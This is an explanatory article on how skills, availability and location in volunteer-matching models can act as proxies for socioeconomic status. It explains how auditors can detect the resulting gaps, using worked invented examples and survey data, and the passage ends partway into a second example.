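# Proxies for Socioeconomic Status in Volunteer-Matching Models and How to Detect Them Without Collecting Protected Attributes

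## Volunteer matching, socioeconomic status and proxies

Volunteer matching pairs people who want to give unpaid time with organisations that need it. A coordinator can do this by hand, but large platforms leave most of the sorting to software. A volunteer-matching model is software that ranks or selects roles for volunteers, or volunteers for roles or notifications. These models affect many people because more than a quarter of Americans formally volunteer, according to Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026), and many of them find their roles online.

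Volunteer-matching models use data such as a person's skills, availability, location and volunteering history. Each of these can carry information about socioeconomic status, even though none measures it directly. Professional skills tend to come with higher salaries, for example, and a postcode gives some indication of its residents' wealth and class. A model can therefore steer the better roles towards better-off volunteers even when nobody has recorded who is better off. Without that record, the problem is also hard to detect, because an auditor has no groups to compare.

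### How the software matches people to roles

The simplest matching system is a searchable list. VolunteerMatch, an American site that merged with the nonprofit jobs board Idealist in early 2025, worked this way for years. A user typed in a zip code and saw roles ordered by distance and by how recently they were posted. Everyone in the same zip code saw the same roles in the same order.

Nearly all the inputs to a ranking of this kind describe the role rather than the volunteer. *Online Algorithms for Matching Platforms with Multi-Channel Traffic* (2022) lists the details VolunteerMatch's database held on each role: the posting date, the location or virtual status, whether the timing was fixed or flexible, the number of volunteers needed, and the causes the organisation supported, from a list of 29. The only information the original ranking needed about the volunteer was a zip code, and it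 made no predictions about individuals. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* says the ranking was meant to maximise the total number of connections between volunteers and roles. The site has since switched to a ranking that moves a role down the list once people have signed up for it.

Volunteers mostly stand to lose time and goodwill. People apply to the roles they see first, so if fifty sign up for a role that needs one person, forty-nine are left without a role and, according to Stanford University's account, may be less likely to apply again. People whose neighbourhoods have few charities are also shown roles further away, which is a much bigger problem for those without a car.

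Food rescue organisations carry surplus food from shops and restaurants to charities, and they can't wait for volunteers to browse a list of trips. Volunteers claim trips in an app, and when a trip goes unclaimed, the platform notifies some of them. At Food Rescue U.S., a platform with sites across the country, volunteers claimed about 78% of trips before the day of the trip (Manshadi and Rodilitz, 2020, *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing*), and the other 22% or so needed a notification.

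Whom to nudge is a real choice, because people who get too many notifications stop reading them. Manshadi and Rodilitz give each pair of volunteer and task a match probability: the chance that this volunteer, if notified and paying attention, will take this task. If the platform notifies two attentive volunteers whose probabilities are *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one of them accepts is

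1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, the trip has a 55% chance of going ahead. Replacing the second volunteer with another at 0.5 raises the chance to 75%. Software that maximises completed trips will therefore tend to favour people with high match probabilities, while saving some of them for later trips. The formula has no term for who received the invitation or how long others have gone without one.

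The probabilities come from past behaviour. Fang (2024), in *AI for Food Rescue*, describes the cycle at 412 Food Rescue, which began in Pittsburgh. A neural network uses attributes of the volunteer and the trip to estimate the probability that the volunteer will claim it. The platform notifies likely claimants, observes who takes the trip, and retrains the network on the result. The older, distance-based rule first notified everyone within five miles, 964 people on average. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes the replacement as notifying "the most likely volunteers" for each trip. Shi (2025), in *Scalable, Sustainable, Generalizable, and Responsible AI for Public Sector*, reports that the replacement is now a full part of the organisation's management platform, which engages more than 45,000 volunteers.

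A volunteer-matching model can learn to favor fast responses even if nobody lists response speed as an input. If the first person to accept a trip gets it, that person also becomes the positive example in the next round of training. Someone who can check a phone on a weekday morning therefore builds up a record that someone working on a production line cannot. A similar problem arose at Feeding America, a network of American food banks, though it involved food agencies rather than individual volunteers. Its software used responsiveness to help rank the agencies to which it offered donated food, and gave each of them 90 minutes to reply. Research described by Stanford University found that small agencies often missed donations they wanted because nobody was free to check the system or because they had no means of collecting the food. A volunteer's slow reply could similarly be a sign of a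 strict employer.

Volunteers can get too many notifications inviting them to help, so Food Rescue U.S. limits notifications to one a week in many places. A person who gets none has to look for trips in the app, where regulars may already hold the weekly ones. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Nonprofits Can Better Engage Volunteers* points out that when existing volunteers adopt recurring tasks, fewer openings remain for newcomers.

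Skills-based matching scores how well a person's profile fits the description of a role. The United Nations Volunteers programme (UNV), which recruits volunteers for UN agencies and their partners, does this when someone applies. According to UNV's *Refining AI for recruitment and exploring new opportunities*, the software compares fields from the candidate's profile and motivation statement with the assignment description and gives a relevance score. Recruiters see applicants listed by score, and a person then decides the shortlist. UNV used decisions from the platform's first year, covering over 30,000 shortlisted applicants and 9,000 selections, to tune the matching engine, so the preferences of earlier recruiters affect later scores. VOLO's *Transforming Recruitment with AI*, a contractor's account of its work for UNV, describes language models that generate the scores and identify where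 a candidate's qualifications fall short. In 2026 UNV introduced another recruitment platform, AURA, with candidate matching and side-by-side comparison of shortlists.

Companies buy similar software for their staff volunteering schemes. *AI-Powered Volunteer Matching*, Siddhant's guide from the vendor Goodera, lists five inputs: skills and professional background, interests, availability, location or time zone, and the person's history of signing up for, finishing or skipping past opportunities. Skills usually carry the most weight. The software turns the inputs into a relevance score for each pairing of employee and opportunity, which predicts whether the employee will be suitable and will complete the opportunity. Some schemes also set a hard threshold, such as the seven years' experience PayPal requires for its pro bono projects, where staff provide professional services for free.

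A low score for a skilled placement does an applicant more harm than a low position on other lists, because skilled placements look best on a CV. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may never reach an applicant near the bottom of a long list, even though that applicant has not been formally rejected.

### Socioeconomic status and its measures

Socioeconomic status is a person's position by income, education, occupation and family background. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give different results for the same person. For example, Kerry is an invented volunteer aged 31. Her father drove a bus and her mother cleaned offices. She has a master's degree in history, works three days a week on the front desk of a museum, and rents a room in a prosperous part of town.

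| Measure | What it records | Where it puts Kerry |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Money coming in now, to the person or the household | Low |
| Education | Highest qualification | High |
| Occupation | Current type of job, grouped into classes | Low to middle |
| Parental occupation | Job of the main earner in the childhood home, often at about age 14 | Low |
| Area | An area deprivation index: an official or academic score of how disadvantaged a small area is | High |

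None of the five is a mistake, because they describe different things and partly different times of life. Income can change within a month, and a student from a rich family may have almost none. Qualifications mean something different for a seventy-year-old, who left school when few people went to university, than for a thirty-year-old graduate. Parental occupation describes where somebody started, which may not be where they ended up. An area score describes a whole neighbourhood, and Kerry has less money than her neighbours.

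An auditor has to choose a measure of socioeconomic status, and that choice can determine the finding. Suppose a skills-based model gives weight to degrees and ranks Kerry near the top. Her ranking is a good result for a high-status volunteer if the auditor groups people by education, but for someone from a low-status background if the auditor groups them by parental occupation. Neither reading is wrong, but an auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can pick the more convenient one.

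### Proxies and fairness through unawareness

The protected attribute is the characteristic by which an audit compares groups. The term comes from discrimination law, and socioeconomic status fits it awkwardly because many of those laws do not protect it. A proxy is a permitted feature that reveals something about the protected attribute. Siddhant gives job title and office location as examples of data that look neutral but can correlate with demographic factors. One feature can be enough to reveal status, though sometimes several reveal it only in combination.

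To see whether any of this affects volunteers, an auditor would start with the match rate, which is the share of a group's volunteers whom the platform shortlists, notifies or places. The choice among these three matters because a platform can notify groups at the same rate and still place them at very different rates. Suppose 300 of a platform's 1,000 volunteers live in low-income households, and over a month the platform notifies 60 of those 300 and 280 of the other 700. The match rates for notification are 20% and 40%. That gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is unfair, because the low-income volunteers may have offered fewer free hours.

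The arithmetic is simple, but it requires knowing who the 300 are. Some software companies treat not knowing such things about their users as a virtue. Fairness through unawareness is the practice of leaving a protected attribute out of a model and treating the model as fair for that reason. PushFar, which sells mentor-matching software, gives an example under the heading "No Demographic Data by Default". The company says that by default its platform never looks at or asks for characteristics such as gender, sexuality or age, although clients can add the questions. It presents this as one of the ways its algorithm removes unconscious bias. PushFar's list does not mention income or class, but a volunteer platform could make the same argument about socioeconomic status.

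UNV's *Utilizing artificial intelligence for equitable and efficient volunteer selection* describes how the organization removed gender-identifying data from its machine-learning datasets and hid candidates' photographs while preparing the platform it launched in 2021. UNV also planned real-time reports on inclusiveness and fairness. These reports matter because someone would then be checking outcomes as well as inputs.

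Leaving data out stops recruiters from reacting to photographs and platforms from leaking income figures. But a model with no income data can still treat rich and poor applicants differently. If earlier recruiters preferred managers, and the model scores applicants by how closely they resemble the people those recruiters chose, managers will continue to score well whether or not the data includes income. Without income data, nobody at the platform can calculate the 20% and 40% figures either.

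### Why unequal matching matters when the work is unpaid

Whether match rates matter depends on what the volunteer role offers. People who miss out on a role lose no wages. A role such as driving crates of bread across town also offers little else, and many people would prefer not to be notified about it.

Some roles offer experience that a person can't easily get elsewhere. Josh Fryday, who runs California's state service programme, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024) about students who had wanted to do engineering or climate work, ended up tutoring children from low-income families, and now want to become teachers. This is an anecdote from an official whose job is to promote volunteering, but it is plausible. Other roles bring contacts, and a few months on a charity's finance project can lead to a reference from its director. Such experience and contacts are worth most to people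 who don't already get them through family or work.

School governors, charity trustees and members of residents' panels are often volunteers, and they help decide how to spend money and whom to hire. If software fills those seats mainly with well-paid professionals because they list the most skills, the people who depend most on the school or charity have less say in running it. Siddhant warns that a model trained on past decisions can inherit patterns in who got leadership-track opportunities and who got routine ones. A platform might therefore place richer and poorer volunteers at the same overall rate but give the leadership roles to the richer ones and the routine work to the poorer ones. For that reason, auditing trustee appointments or UN assignments matters more than auditing litter-picking.

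Nonprofit Quarterly's *How to Build a Truly Inclusive Nonprofit Volunteer Program* describes a survey of 564 certified volunteer administrators and follow-up discussion groups. Most nonprofits hoped to attract a broad base of volunteers, but many administrators admitted that they lacked one. Diversity here covers much more than socioeconomic status, and the lack of it may begin well before any software ranks anyone.

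### Fairness to volunteers and fairness to organisations

Researchers who work with volunteer platforms often write about equity, usually between the organisations or places that need help. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* defines it as the number of opportunities each week that get at least one connection. Daniela Saban, one of the researchers behind the redesign, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the aim was to give all the opportunities a more equal chance of appearing where people will see them. In *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement*, Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025) also use the phrase "match rates", but for communities. They focus on districts where food trips go unclaimed, and propose allowing more notifications for trips there.

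These are worthwhile aims, but they are separate from fairness to volunteers. For example, ten charities might need one volunteer each and have twenty equally suitable applicants between them, half of them well off and half not. If all ten places go to the well-off applicants, every charity has its volunteer and the platform scores perfectly on VolunteerMatch's definition, but the placement rate is 100% for well-off applicants and zero for the others. The reverse can also happen, with sign-ups that split evenly by income but all go to the same two charities.

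A larger notification allowance for a neglected suburb means more invitations, but whether they reach poorer volunteers depends on who lives within range, who owns a car and who is free when the food is ready.

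## How permitted features come to stand in for status

A food rescue platform has good reason to ask whether volunteers own a car and are free on weekday mornings, but both answers depend partly on how much money a volunteer has.

### Why a feature carries information about status

Sometimes status causes the feature, as when parents with money pay for a course that later appears on a volunteer's profile. In other cases, something else causes both. If a town's main employer closes, residents lose income and local charities lose donors, so residents may also end up further from the nearest volunteer role.

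*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) is about EU law, but its account of proxies also applies to volunteer matching. It draws separate causal diagrams for features that the protected attribute causes and features linked to it in other ways, and points out that both produce a statistical association. Some researchers call only the first kind proxies. A matching model learns from associations alone, so it can't distinguish the two. Anyone trying to close the gap needs to know which kind they are dealing with, because free courses would help people whose parents couldn't pay for one but wouldn't change the distance to the nearest charity.

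Weerts and colleagues also distinguish *proxy capacity*, the extent to which someone could recover the protected attribute from a feature, from *proxy use*, the extent to which the feature influences the model's predictions. A photograph of a face reveals skin colour, for example, but a system that processes photographs doesn't necessarily treat people differently because of it. A charity may store postcodes only to post out name badges. The postcodes have proxy capacity for status, but they can't affect a ranking that never receives them. A model that does receive a revealing feature may still give it almost no weight if other features predict the outcome better.

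The simplest check for proxy use is to change one feature, hold the others fixed and see whether the score moves, but this can miss indirect effects. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives heavy weight to years of programming experience and hardly any to degree subject. Changing only the subject barely moves an applicant's score. But people who study computing start programming earlier, so the subject still affects the score through the years of experience. A volunteer's job title could affect their score in the same way if the model ignored the title but relied on how many boards the person had sat on.

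### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals the protected attribute, while a complex proxy is a set of features that reveal it only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Once the school has many female graduates, neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be a man. The same could happen with status if, for example, a school charged fees until 2005 and then became free. The school's name and a leaving year before 2005 would together show that somebody paid for the volunteer's education, but a reviewer who checked one field at a time would probably approve both.

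Even simple proxies can be hard to spot, because one value of a feature may reveal a lot while the rest reveal little. Weerts and colleagues examined an American census dataset that records each person's relationship to the householder. This field's association with sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men. Other values, such as "own child", reveal much less about sex and lower the average.

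Combining weak predictors can also produce a stronger one. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of guessing gender from web browsing. Visiting Pinterest was slightly more common among American women than men, a difference far too small to identify anyone's gender. A browsing history contains many such hints, which together allow a fairly accurate guess.

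A simplified case shows how fast this happens. Suppose two groups are the same size and differ slightly on each of *n* features, by *d* standard deviations. If the features follow normal distributions and are independent within each group, the best possible guess about a person's group is right with probability

Φ(*d*√*n* / 2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. With *d* at 0.2, one feature gives 54% accuracy, hardly better than tossing a coin. Twenty-five features give 69%, and a hundred give 84%. Real features overlap, so each new one adds less than this. A postcode tells an auditor less about someone whose job title is already known.

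Removing a protected attribute from the data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee fairness. If the remaining features contain the same information, training can produce much the same model as before. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the approach generally insufficient for this reason.

Leaving the attribute out can still narrow gaps between groups. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained models on American census data and Swiss records of job-seekers, with and without attributes such as sex, race or citizenship. Leaving the attribute out reduced the gap in favourable predictions by roughly 15% to 80%, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. They also used the Swiss data to imitate an Austrian design that would deny job training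 to people with the poorest predicted prospects. One of their models put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that category when gender was an input, and 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men when it was not.

The gap shrank from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6. Most volunteer platforms never recorded status, so they already have whatever benefit comes from leaving it out, but they still have to worry about the remaining gap.

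### An invented shortlist

In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 volunteers, 300 of whom have low socioeconomic status. A certain professional skill appears on the profiles of 20% of the low-status volunteers and 60% of the others. On weekdays, 25% of the low-status volunteers and 50% of the others are free. Within each group, people with the skill are as likely to be free as people without it. The platform shortlists people who have the skill and are free on weekdays.

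| Profile | Low-status volunteers | Other volunteers | Low-status share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and free weekdays | 15 | 210 | 7% |
| Skill only | 45 | 210 | 18% |
| Free weekdays only | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Neither | 180 | 140 | 56% |

The shortlist admits 5% of low-status volunteers (0.20 × 0.25) and 30% of the others (0.60 × 0.50). Requiring only the skill would have favoured the others by three to one, and requiring only free weekdays by two to one. Requiring both multiplies these ratios, favouring the others by six to one.

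The last column shows what the profile reveals about status. The Bayes factor is how many times likelier a feature value is inside the group than outside it. Lacking the skill is twice as likely among low-status volunteers (80% against 40%), and lacking free weekdays is one and a half times as likely (75% against 50%). Because the two are independent within each group, the factors multiply to give 3. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on proxies in lending, uses the standard rule for turning this into a probability:

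odds after seeing the profile = Bayes factor × odds before.

Before the feature is known, the odds that a volunteer is of low status are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.29, which is a probability of 56%. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all volunteers who are of low status. If the base rate were only 10%, the same factor of 3 would raise the probability to just 25%.

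People who are free on weekdays but lack the skill have a 30% chance of being of low status, the same as the whole pool, because one of these facts doubles the odds and the other halves them.

The data is unreliable for identifying poorer individuals. Assuming that all 320 people with neither feature were of low status would be wrong for 140 of them. But the shortlist admits better-off people at six times the rate of poorer people. A platform could truthfully say that it can't tell who is poor and still have a very large gap in its match rates.

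These shortlist rates depend on the assumption that skill and weekday availability are independent. If every low-status volunteer with the skill were also free on weekdays, 20% of the group would reach the shortlist instead of 5%. If none of them were free, nobody from the group would. For the other volunteers, the possible range is 10% to 50%. The gap could therefore reverse, with 20% of low-status volunteers shortlisted against 10% of the rest. When a role requires both a skill and a particular schedule, the auditor has to count the volunteers who have both, because the shortlist rate can't be calculated from the separate percentages alone.

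### Past placements as training labels

A person wrote the rule in the invented shortlist, but a trained model learns its rule from labels, the recorded outcomes it tries to predict, such as whether a coordinator placed each past applicant. If earlier recruiters preferred managers, the labels contain that preference. Weerts and colleagues state more generally that if the outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

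Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much proxies and skewed labels each contribute, using five tabular datasets about people or communities and two medical image datasets. None of the models received the protected attribute. To measure the strength of the proxies, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the attribute from everything else. They scored this model by how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

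They then deliberately changed a fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, but left the test labels unchanged. The gap in the table below is the difference between the groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model found. On a volunteer platform, that share would correspond to the share of suitable people the model recommends. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

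| Task and attribute | Proxy strength | Gap, labels unchanged | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
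| Credit risk, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The X-rays reveal gender almost perfectly, yet the model treated men and women nearly the same until the researchers skewed the labels. In the income data, the gap by marital status was 0.36 even before the researchers added any bias. The original income labels already differed by group, with 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people having high incomes, whereas the X-ray labels were positive for 41% of men and 40% of women. The proxies most likely let the income model reproduce the difference already in its labels.

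Where proxies were weak, altering the labels widened the gap much less but still did harm. In the reoffending data, the model couldn't easily separate the groups, so the altered labels worsened its results for both. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on positive and negative cases) fell from 0.67 to 0.55. As the researchers weakened the proxies in the income data by deleting the features most correlated with gender, one at a time, the altered labels had less effect on the gap.

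Ceccon and colleagues also found that the number of disadvantaged people in the training data mattered surprisingly little. Removing the group left the gap roughly unchanged in most datasets. A charity that discovers a gap might want to add more records of low-income volunteers, but this could make the model worse if those records reflect whom coordinators used to turn down. The researchers warn against treating the finding as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce data about disadvantaged groups to test models rather than to train them.

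None of the datasets concerns volunteering, and none of the attributes is socioeconomic status. Flipping labels at random is also a crude model of a coordinator's preferences, which would affect some low-status volunteers more than others. The sizes of these gaps therefore shouldn't be applied to volunteer platforms. Proxies and skewed labels probably interact the same way there, because the interaction doesn't depend on which attribute the proxies reveal.

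### When the model selects its own examples

When a platform retrains its model on its own results, as 412 Food Rescue does, the model's decisions begin to determine its training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several ways this happens, including one in which only people who receive a favourable decision produce a new label. A hiring model, for example, gets performance data only on the people hired. In the invented shortlist, the next round of training would include results for 210 better-off volunteers and 15 low-status ones. The platform would have no results for the other 285 low-status volunteers, who might have been excellent.

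Pagan and colleagues also describe rejected people who stop applying. If 40% of those who miss the shortlist leave the platform, the pool loses 114 low-status volunteers and 196 others, and the low-status share drops from 30% to 27% after a single round. The match rates might stay at 5% and 30% throughout, so an auditor who watched only those rates wouldn't notice the pool changing. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar decline in which disadvantaged users of recommendation software get progressively worse recommendations.

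Feedback can also reduce a gap. If the same few professionals get every invitation and tire of them, their acceptance rates will fall and the model may start inviting other people.

The best evidence on how much a model's design matters comes from hiring. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company, nearly 90,000 over 40 months according to MIT Sloan. Of the applicants the company's human recruiters chose to interview, 9.4% were Black or Hispanic. A conventional model, trained on past outcomes and updated as new ones came in, would have cut that share to 4.2%.

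A second model, used for comparison, gives extra credit for uncertainty. If two applicants have the same predicted chance of being hired, it ranks the one with the less certain prediction higher, because interviewing that person provides more information. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of the people it selected for interviews. A version with no access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

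Both models did well by the company's own standard. Li and colleagues estimate that the company would eventually have hired 32% of the conventional model's picks and 27% of the exploring model's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. They had to estimate because nobody knows how applicants who never got an interview would have done. These results suggest that a volunteer platform could see its completion rate rise and not notice that a group was disappearing from its shortlists.

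The study is about race and well-paid jobs, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for socioeconomic status and volunteering. Giving a chance to candidates whose suitability is uncertain should do little harm when a bad match wastes an afternoon, but it does more when food spoils as a result.

### When a revealing feature is justified

Deleting every feature that reveals status would leave very little to match on. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online guide, explains that removing every proxy usually isn't viable, partly because nobody can foresee every combination of features that could act as a proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who point out that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies. Removing them makes the decisions less accurate.

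Suppose the skill in the invented example is translation. (It would be unusual for 60% of a platform's better-off volunteers to be able to translate, but the arithmetic is the same.) A refugee charity needs someone to translate letters from a landlord. The volunteer has to know both languages, because sending someone who doesn't could lead to a family losing its home. A food bank that needs people to pack boxes has no reason to require a second language.

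One way to take this into account is to compare only people who can do the task. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the relevant figures conditional acceptance rates. For every value *w* of the legitimate requirement, the test asks whether

P(shortlisted | requirement = *w*, low status) = P(shortlisted | requirement = *w*, not low status).

Among volunteers who can translate, 15 of the 60 low-status people and 210 of the 420 others reach the shortlist, or 25% against 50%. Since everyone in this comparison has the skill, the gap comes from the weekday requirement, which makes little sense for letters that a volunteer could translate at home in the evening. Without that requirement, every translator would reach the shortlist. That would be 20% of all low-status volunteers and 60% of the others, a gap the charity could reasonably defend because it needs people who can read the letters.

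For food packing, the relevant comparison is among people who are free on weekdays. In that group, the shortlist includes 20% of low-status volunteers and 60% of the others. The gap comes entirely from a skill that packing doesn't require. Dropping the skill would bring the overall rates to 25% for low-status volunteers and 50% for the others. An evening shift might narrow the gap further.

With this approach, whoever chooses the requirement can make the gap vanish. Among people who both have the skill and are free on weekdays, the food-packing shortlist admits 100% of both groups, so the test doesn't flag a rule that requires translators to pack boxes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against conditioning on the mechanism that causes the discrimination, and give the example of an ill-intentioned employer who demands more education than the job needs. A charity could do the same without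 ill intent by copying an old role description. PayPal's seven-year experience threshold for pro bono projects might be sensible, but someone should be able to explain why five years wouldn't be enough.

Requiring an essential skill can still exclude people who have it, because the model uses only the skills that people list. Someone who has interpreted for her parents at the doctor's since she was twelve may never have thought of it as a skill to list. Suppose another 60 low-status volunteers could translate the letters but don't list translation, along with 42 of the others. A shortlist of everyone who lists it would then include 50% of the low-status volunteers who can do the work and 91% of the others. An audit that compared only people who list the skill would find no gap.

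A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a technical compromise for features, such as a degree, that are relevant to a job but also associated with race. The training method lets the model use the degree for its relevance but not as a substitute for race. A volunteer platform would have trouble applying this to status, because the method starts with data that includes the protected attribute. The method also can't establish whether the role needs a degree.

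People who know the work should decide which volunteers to compare when judging the model. For translating letters, it is fair to compare only people who can translate, provided that someone has checked how the platform establishes who can. For packing boxes, the comparison should include everyone who can turn up. In both cases, an auditor should report the overall gap alongside the gap within the comparison group, so that a charity that relies on a requirement has to defend it openly.

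## What surveys show about skills, schedules and status

National surveys record people's volunteering and their education, job or income in the same interview, whereas few volunteer platforms collect both. The surveys can therefore show which features correlate with socioeconomic status in the general population.

The main American source is the Civic Engagement and Volunteering (CEV) Supplement. The Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service and volunteering, add its questions to a large household survey every two years. The newest wave came out on 1 December 2026, and AmeriCorps' *2025 CEV Update* dates its interviews to September 2025. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026) lists differences by socioeconomic status among the survey's topics but gives no rates. AmeriCorps' detailed briefs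 use the September 2023 wave, which had about 47,000 respondents aged 16 and over.

### Who volunteers

The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) reports that 28.3% of Americans had volunteered through an organisation in the year before the 2023 survey. WHYY's *Volunteers came back to nonprofits in 2023, after the pandemic tanked participation* reports that people with higher incomes did so at higher rates. An undated AmeriCorps table shows large differences by education. Its rates are consistent with the 2021 survey, when the pandemic had pushed the national rate down to 23.2%.

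| Highest qualification | Volunteered through an organisation | Helped neighbours informally |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 42.2% | 63.4% |
| Bachelor's degree | 31.5% | 57.9% |
| Associate degree, academic | 25.6% | 53.0% |
| Associate degree, occupational | 22.4% | 52.4% |
| Some college, no degree | 21.1% | 48.2% |
| High school | 13.5% | 46.6% |
| Less than high school | 13.7% | 37.2% |

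People who never finished high school volunteered as much as people who did, probably because the survey includes 16- and 17-year-olds. Most of them were still at school, and 28.2% volunteered. Among people aged 25 and over, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014) reported 2013 volunteering rates of 9.0% for those without a high school diploma, 16.7% for high school graduates and 39.8% for college graduates. An auditor who groups volunteers by qualification should therefore leave out teenagers, because a doctor's daughter who is still at school would otherwise count as a low-status volunteer.

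The gap may have narrowed since 2021. The Census Bureau found that people without a high school education and people with family incomes under $25,000 were among the groups with the largest relative gains between 2021 and 2023. But a group that starts from a low rate can have a large relative gain without closing the gap. If one group's rate rises from 10% to 14% and another's rises from 40% to 44%, their relative gains are 40% and 10%, and the gap is still 30 points.

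Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. AmeriCorps' *Volunteering and Civic Life in America* (2024) reports that the national rate jumped from 25% to 30% at least partly because the agencies moved the volunteering question within the questionnaire in 2017. The 2013 figures are useful for ranking the groups, but not for measuring change since then.

England has a similar pattern. The *Community Life Survey 2024/25* (2025), a government survey with more than 175,000 responses, found that 17% of adults volunteered through a group or club at least once a month. The rate was 21% among people in higher managerial, administrative and professional occupations and 11% among people in routine and manual ones. It was 23% in the least deprived tenth of areas and 11% in the most deprived tenth. The national rate was 18% in the following year's survey, according to Civil Society's *Volunteering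 rates increase but still failing to meet pre-pandemic levels* (2026).

If each tenth of areas holds roughly the same number of adults, these differences mean that about 6% of England's monthly volunteers live in the most deprived tenth and about 14% in the least deprived. A platform could therefore have few volunteers of low socioeconomic status before its software ranks anybody.

### Professional skills

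Matching models usually score skills, but surveys provide less evidence about skills than about qualifications. In the 2013 data, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree were more likely than others to give professional or management help, or to tutor. That finding is old, and it covers the tasks people did, which may not reflect their skills. Coordinators may have asked graduates to do the accounts because they had degrees.

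The link between many professional skills and status is fairly clear even without survey data. People mostly learn to audit accounts or draft contracts in well-paid jobs, and occupation is one of the measures of status. In the English figures on occupation, people in such jobs are also more likely to volunteer, so they will probably make up a larger share of a platform's volunteers than of the population.

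Other skills could have the opposite association. A food bank might need someone who can drive a forklift or cook for two hundred people, and those skills are probably more common among manual workers. None of these surveys measures skills individually, so this is a guess. If it is right, how well skills predict status depends partly on the sign-up form. A form that lists "strategy" and "marketing" but not "catering" would make manual workers look unskilled, and careful training of the model could not recover the missing skills.

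### Control over working hours

Work is the most common reason people give for not volunteering more. The *Community Life Survey 2024/25* asked some of the adults who had not volunteered formally every month, and 51% cited work commitments, 32% said they did other things in their spare time, and 22% said they had children to look after. But a surgeon and a warehouse picker could both cite work commitments, so the answer is a weak indicator of status.

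A predictable schedule may matter more than the number of free hours. Points of Light, an American nonprofit that promotes volunteering, surveyed 1,207 people for its April 2026 progress report on a national volunteer strategy. Lack of time was a barrier for 69% of them, unpredictable schedules for 65%, and stress or burnout for 56%.

An app that asks volunteers to tick their free slots for the coming month suits people who know their hours that far ahead. Someone whose manager posts the rota on Friday for the following week may have plenty of free time but can't say a month ahead when it will be. If she leaves the form blank, the model will treat her as unavailable. If she guesses and then cancels, her record will make her look unreliable.

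Points of Light also surveyed 1,116 organisations. Of these, 88% offered recurring roles, and 53% said those roles were the hardest to fill. Among the individuals surveyed, 66% favoured opportunities they could schedule themselves, and 47% preferred one-time or drop-in options. A model that rewards regular availability is therefore useful to organisations, which makes it harder to argue for removing the feature.

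Unpredictable hours are plausibly a proxy for low pay, given how many shop and restaurant jobs run on changing rotas, but the 65% figure doesn't show this because it includes people on all incomes. To measure the link, an auditor would need figures on how much notice workers get of their shifts, broken down by pay, ideally from the same people who answered the volunteering questions.

People who name a barrier to volunteering may still volunteer. Childcare is a common barrier in England, yet in the undated American table 30.0% of parents with a child under 18 volunteered, against 21.1% of people with no child in the household. Schools and sports clubs presumably recruit many parents. A platform therefore shouldn't infer from the Points of Light percentages how often people with irregular hours will volunteer.

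### When free weekdays indicate low income

In the previous section's invented shortlist, better-off volunteers were twice as likely to be free on weekdays. That assumption may be reasonable for a pool of employees, since a consultant can often move a meeting while a cashier can't leave the till. But retired people, students and people without jobs also have free weekdays, and many of them have low incomes.

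These groups make up a substantial part of the volunteer population. In England, 23% of people aged 65 to 74 volunteered formally every month, compared with 11% of those aged 25 to 34. People who had never worked or were long-term unemployed volunteered slightly more than people in routine and manual jobs (13% against 11%), although an auditor going by occupational class alone might have expected them to volunteer least.

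Another invented platform shows how the direction can reverse. It has 1,000 volunteers, 600 of whom are in work.

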